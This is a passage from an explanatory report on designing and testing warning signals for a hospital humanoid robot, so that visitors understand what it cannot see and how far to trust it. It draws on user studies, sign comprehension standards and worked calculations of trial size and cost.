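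### What visitors get wrong

The design team should start with people who have never encountered the robot. It could show them the humanoid holding its crate and ask them to predict specific behavior, such as whether the robot would stop for a child crawling in front of it. A general question about trust would miss the dangerous errors. In *More than just a Tool* (2024), a small study of delivery robots, 8 of 12 participants expressed complete trust in the robots' capabilities, and one thought it "very clear that the robot had full perception".

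Demonstration videos are a poor guide to what a robot can do. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, asked 9,341 people in six countries whether the robot in each video could do its task in the real world or only in a laboratory. Those who saw the videos without explanations were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and overestimated the robot 44% of the time. Text disclosing any computer-generated images or remote control raised the share of right answers by only 1.5 percentage points, and this gain was no longer detectable in later videos without the text. The hospital therefore can't count on more honest advertising to correct visitors' beliefs.

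The team can then list each likely error beside a way to make it harmless.

| What a visitor may assume | What is true | Change to make first | Message still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can see the floor | The crate blocks its floor camera | Smaller crates and a sensor at shin height | "Keep children back", if the view is still blocked |
| A robot standing still will stay there | It may set off at any moment | Waiting bays away from doors | "About to move" |
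| It will stop if someone shouts | It does not respond to speech | A stop control that people can reach safely | A label on the control |
| It will step aside for people | It keeps to its planned path | A route along one side of the corridor | Which side it will pass on |
| It records only what its face points at | Other cameras record too | Deleting images it doesn't need | A notice at the entrance |

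A less common error can be more urgent to correct. Suppose 80% of visitors wrongly think the robot understands speech and 60% wrongly think it can see the floor. The belief about the floor deserves attention first if it leads people to walk toddlers past the robot's feet, while few people who think it understands speech ever shout at it.

### Changing the eyes and the movement

Some misleading features are better fixed by changing the robot's shape than by adding a message. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera has a horizontal field of view of 54.4°, compared with over 180° for humans. Forty-one people wore headsets that altered the robot's appearance or drew its blind areas on the scene. They guessed whether Pepper could see an object they needed to build a model aeroplane.

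With Pepper's ordinary face, 66% of people guessed correctly. Deeper eye sockets raised this to 85%, and virtual blocks on the table that marked the edges of Pepper's view raised it to 95%. People's confidence did not differ between the designs, so people who saw the ordinary face had little sense that they were more likely to be wrong.

The sockets work by geometry. If an opening is *w* wide and the eye sits at depth *d* behind its centre, the eye's view through the opening spans an angle *v*, where:

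*d* = *w* ÷ (2 × tan(*v*/2))

For an angle of 54.4°, the eye has to be set back from its opening by 0.97 times the opening's width, or about 3.9 centimetres for a 4-centimetre opening. A manufacturer could build this recess into a robot's head, so passers-by wouldn't need headsets to see it.

The evidence is promising but thin. The participants were all aged 18 to 30 and made only one guess with each design they saw, and the team compared each design with chance instead of directly with the ordinary face. Deeper eye sockets also wouldn't show that a crate is blocking the robot's view. A shutter that closes over the lenses when this happens might, but visitors could take the closed eyes to mean the robot is switched off.

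Movement can mislead people as well. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) describes a robot that turned in a circle because it had lost track of its position. Onlookers who didn't know why it was turning could think it was drawing their attention to something nearby. The humanoid should check its position in a waiting bay, or in a way that doesn't look like pointing.

### Choosing messages and starting them in time

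After these changes, visitors need only a few signals from the robot. It can show which side it will pass on by moving over early, as the robots in the corridor experiments did. It needs to give a short warning before it sets off and another when it can't see the floor. It doesn't need to show its uncertainty as a percentage, because it can slow down by itself. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend making a robot's movement more predictable as its uncertainty rises.

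Requests for help should go to staff. In the campus study with the peephole, Yu and colleagues found that people who helped the robot felt empowered and grew fond of it. In a hospital, the same request could draw visitors and their children towards a heavy machine that is already having trouble.

Lights and speech can do different jobs in a warning. When Schreiter and colleagues tested a pulsing red light, 77% of people across their online and museum groups understood that it meant an error. Only 39% understood a pulsing white light meant as a request for attention, while 85% understood a wave with a spoken request. The humanoid could therefore use a red light to show that something is wrong and a spoken instruction that puts the action first: "Please keep children back. I can't see the floor."

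The team must work out how early to start this warning. Suppose the visitor walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second and the robot approaches her at 0.5, so the gap closes by 1.7 metres each second. She needs one second to notice the voice, three to hear the message and two to take the child's hand and move aside. In those six seconds, the gap closes by 10.2 metres. If she should stay at least a metre from the robot, the message has to start when she is at least 11.2 metres away.

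If she comes round a corner five metres away, she has about 2.4 seconds before she is within a metre. Different wording won't give her more time, so the robot has to stop before the corner whenever it can't see the floor, or stay out of that corridor.

The warning also can't depend on detecting the toddler, so the red light should come on when the view is blocked and stay on until it clears. The robot can play the spoken message only when it detects an adult or approaches a door, so that it doesn't talk constantly.

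### Keeping the signal true, even when it breaks

A robot's signals can contradict its movements if separate programs control them. The display might show "passing on your left" while the planner switches to the right to avoid a trolley. To prevent this, the robot should announce a side only after its controller has fixed that choice. If the plan has to change, the robot should stop, cancel the old message and only then start the new movement. It should report that it has stopped only when a sensor confirms this, since its legs may still be moving after a stop command.

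The signals themselves can also fail. If the red light burns out, visitors will see the same thing as when the floor is in full view. The robot can check the current through the light and use a microphone to confirm that its loudspeaker is working. If either check fails, it should treat this as a fault in the whole robot, because it was allowed to walk among visitors partly because it could warn them.

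Pagliarani and colleagues call for a simple, recognisable fallback when a robot leaves the conditions its makers tested it in. A wheeled robot could gradually stop. A humanoid may fall if it cuts its power, so it would need to put down anything it is carrying, crouch beside a wall and call a member of staff. A picture printed on its front, showing that children should be kept away from its feet, would still work if the battery died.

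### Comparing beliefs with abilities

In October 2026, Pagliarani and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating such a robot as a whole. It covers whether the robot keeps physical risk within limits, whether people can anticipate its movements, and whether they have accurate beliefs about it. For the second, it uses the legibility score and a matching measure of predictability. The framework reports the results separately, so a friendly appearance can't offset a hard collision in a combined score.

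To measure beliefs, researchers ask people to estimate something specific, such as how often the robot will succeed or how far it can see. They then subtract the value they have measured in tests:

Gap = what the person believes − what the robot can do

Suppose tests show that the humanoid stops for 60% of low obstacles. A visitor who expects 95% overestimates it by 35 points, and one who expects 25% underestimates it by 35. These errors average to zero, although the first visitor may lead a child past the robot's feet and the second may turn back for no reason. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want researchers to report overestimates and underestimates separately, along with who the people were, how they were asked and how much they already knew about the robot.

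The framework pairs these beliefs with behaviour recorded in the same session, counting how often people step in or override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily, or pull back to protect themselves. Both matter because a visitor could correctly estimate that the robot misses 40% of low obstacles and still walk past it out of habit. Bystanders usually can't override the robot, so their avoidance and withdrawal will be more informative than their interventions.

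Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate the method with a soft-armed humanoid that hands an elderly patient a cup of water. The team would list the patients, visitors and staff who might be nearby and set contact limits for each group. It would compare the force the patient expects with the force the arms apply, and record whether the patient pulls away. If patients overestimate the risk, the team could offer them a demonstration. This is a worked example, not an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the measures predict injuries or help designers prevent them.

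Asking a visitor whether the robot can see the floor may be enough to make her wonder about it, so researchers in a corridor study should watch how she passes the robot before asking for her estimate.

### Should all robots use the same signs?

Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a standard vocabulary of signals for what robots can and can't do. They compare it to traffic signals, which people learn once and then recognise everywhere. This would especially help bystanders, who may meet many kinds of robot but each only briefly. Every maker now invents its own signals, so what a visitor learns from the hospital's humanoid may not help her understand a delivery robot outside.

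ISO (2024) included signals from robots to people in a technical report on mobile robots in public areas, and in May of that year it registered a proposal for a separate specification on these signals. ISO's committee on transport systems is responsible for the work, so it may suit robots on pavements better than those in hospital corridors.

People may not understand a sign even if it is standard. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on 11 standard chemical warnings. Only two of the signs reached the American benchmark for comprehension, and 25% of the cleaners understood the one for skin irritants. The cleaners had a reason to know the signs, whereas a visitor to the hospital has had less practice and has less time to read them.

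A shared sign could also make robots seem more alike than they are. A "limited view" symbol might mean a ten-centimetre blind spot on one robot and a blind spot covering everything below the knee on another. It would be safer to standardise the instruction, such as "keep children back", and to allow the sign only on robots that need the same distance.

Safety engineers already have tests for whether people understand a symbol. According to *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, the international standard ISO 3864 requires 67% correct answers and the American standard ANSI Z535.3 requires 85%. Of the 22 signs in that study, 13 reached 67% and five reached 85%. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, which used a draft of the American standard, also allows at most 5% of answers to be critical confusions, which are misreadings that could endanger someone, such as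 taking "keep children back" to mean "children welcome".

Schreiter's red error light passes the international test but fails the American one, while the version with speech and gestures passes both with 91%. In the video tests with the robot Spot, written text would also have passed the American test, and speech would have narrowly failed it. But these scores come partly or wholly from online viewers, and people in the Munich museum did much worse.

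The limit on dangerous misreadings deserves more attention than the pass mark. If 2,000 people pass the humanoid every day, a 5% limit would allow 100 dangerous misreadings a day. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 5%, the team would need to test at least 59 people without a single dangerous misreading, which is more people than many studies recruit. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance that 59 people in a row would avoid the mistake would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

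### A trial in the corridor

People who understand a sign on paper may not act on it, so the next test should measure where people walk. The team could ask untrained volunteers to take a small wheeled case to a ward, without telling them the study is about the robot they will meet on the way. The case stands in for the toddler and is too low for the floor camera to detect. A hidden supervisor can stop the robot before it hits anything.

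A volunteer relies on the robot if she pulls the case through the metre in front of it as it walks. *Over-reliance* means doing this when the robot will fail to stop. *Under-reliance* means waiting or turning back when the robot would have stopped.

Researchers should randomly divide the volunteers into four groups. Two groups meet a humanoid with a face, and two meet a plain machine with the same height, speed and sensors. For each body, one group gets the signals and the other gets none. This would test directly whether a humanlike body leads strangers to assume humanlike senses, which the earlier experiments on deference did not do. If over-reliance without a signal is 70% for the humanoid and 50% for the plain machine, the hospital could reduce it by 20 percentage points by choosing the plain machine, without asking visitors to notice or read anything.

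The trials also have to include failures of the signal.

| The robot will | The signal | What the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stays off | Ordinary under-reliance |
| Stop | Gives a false warning | How much needless avoidance the signal causes |
| Fail to stop | Gives a warning | Whether the warning reduces over-reliance |
| Fail to stop | Stays off | Whether people treat silence as a promise of safety |

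Each volunteer should experience at most one failure, because pedestrians in the Leeds simulator became more careful after a single wrong signal. Some volunteers should experience it in their first encounter, since many bystanders will have only one, and others after several weeks of uneventful visits.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) suggests that people's expectations gradually shift towards what a humanoid repeatedly shows them. If it passes someone safely every week for two months, she may stop thinking about its blind spot. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the user who has become overconfident after many routine handovers, which single-session studies can't detect. The robot may also change during those weeks as its software improves or its joints wear, so the team has to measure its abilities again, along with people's beliefs about them.

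A final stage should observe ordinary visitors, who may respond to the robot in ways that a team running only scripted trials would be unlikely to think of. The team could switch the signals on in alternate weeks and compare how visitors behave. *Walking with Robots* (2026) uses video to study how people in transit spaces deal with robots they happen to meet. It also mentions earlier field observations in which children discovered they could play with a robot's sensors, and passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots from the snow.

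### When is a signal worth having?

Suppose the humanoid fails in 10% of encounters and the trial gives the following results. The costs are in units of one needless detour.

| | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, when the robot fails | 70% | 40% |
| Under-reliance, when the robot works | 20% | 25% |
| Expected cost if over-reliance costs 20 and under-reliance 1 | 1.58 | 1.03 |
| Expected cost if both cost 1 | 0.25 | 0.265 |

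The expected cost per encounter is:

failure rate × over-reliance × its cost + success rate × under-reliance × its cost

Without the signal, the weighted total of errors is 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.58. With it, the total falls to 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 1, or about 1.03. If both errors were equally bad, the signal would make things slightly worse, because the needless detours it causes would outnumber the dangerous passes it prevents.

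In this example, the signal is worth having if a case of over-reliance does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a case of under-reliance. If the robot failed in only 1% of encounters, over-reliance would have to do 16.5 times as much harm. A broken hip is far worse than 16 detours, but a bumped suitcase may not be. The calculation leaves out the time people spend reading signals that don't change what they do.

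A small study could easily misrepresent this balance. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) and one trial per person, about 42 people in each group would be enough to detect the fall in over-reliance from 70% to 40%. Detecting the rise in under-reliance from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 in each group. A study of 100 people would therefore probably detect the fall in over-reliance but miss the rise in under-reliance. Researchers should report the range of under-reliance rates that fits their data, and not treat a non-significant rise as no rise.

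### Videos, headsets and hidden operators

Trials with a real humanoid are slow and expensive, so researchers often use videos or virtual reality instead. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that compared robots in the room with the same kinds of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how humanlike the robots seemed, how socially present they felt or how engaged people were.

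This doesn't show that the methods are interchangeable. Results varied widely between studies, and for social presence the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.41 to 0.16, which includes both no difference and a moderate one. The meta-analysis also didn't cover reliance or safety. Esterwood and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found larger effects for physical robots on objective measures, though not on people's ratings. The much lower comprehension scores that Schreiter found in the museum are a strong reason to test signals in person.

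Designers can use videos to rule out wording that even attentive viewers misunderstand. Virtual reality lets people experience failures that would be dangerous in a real corridor, although they know that a virtual robot can't hurt them. Only tests with a physical robot can show whether people hear its warning over a passing trolley or notice its light from behind.

In Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden operator controls a real robot in the corridor, which Aroyo and colleagues warn can lead people to credit the robot with abilities it doesn't have. They cite guidelines under which researchers report the operator's training, error rate and knowledge of the hypothesis. The operator can also see the toddler and knows in advance which trials will fail, so the warnings may be far more accurate than those of any current failure detector. In the last trials before the humanoid enters a public corridor,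 the robot's own software should therefore decide when to warn people, even if it sometimes stays silent because it hasn't detected the danger.
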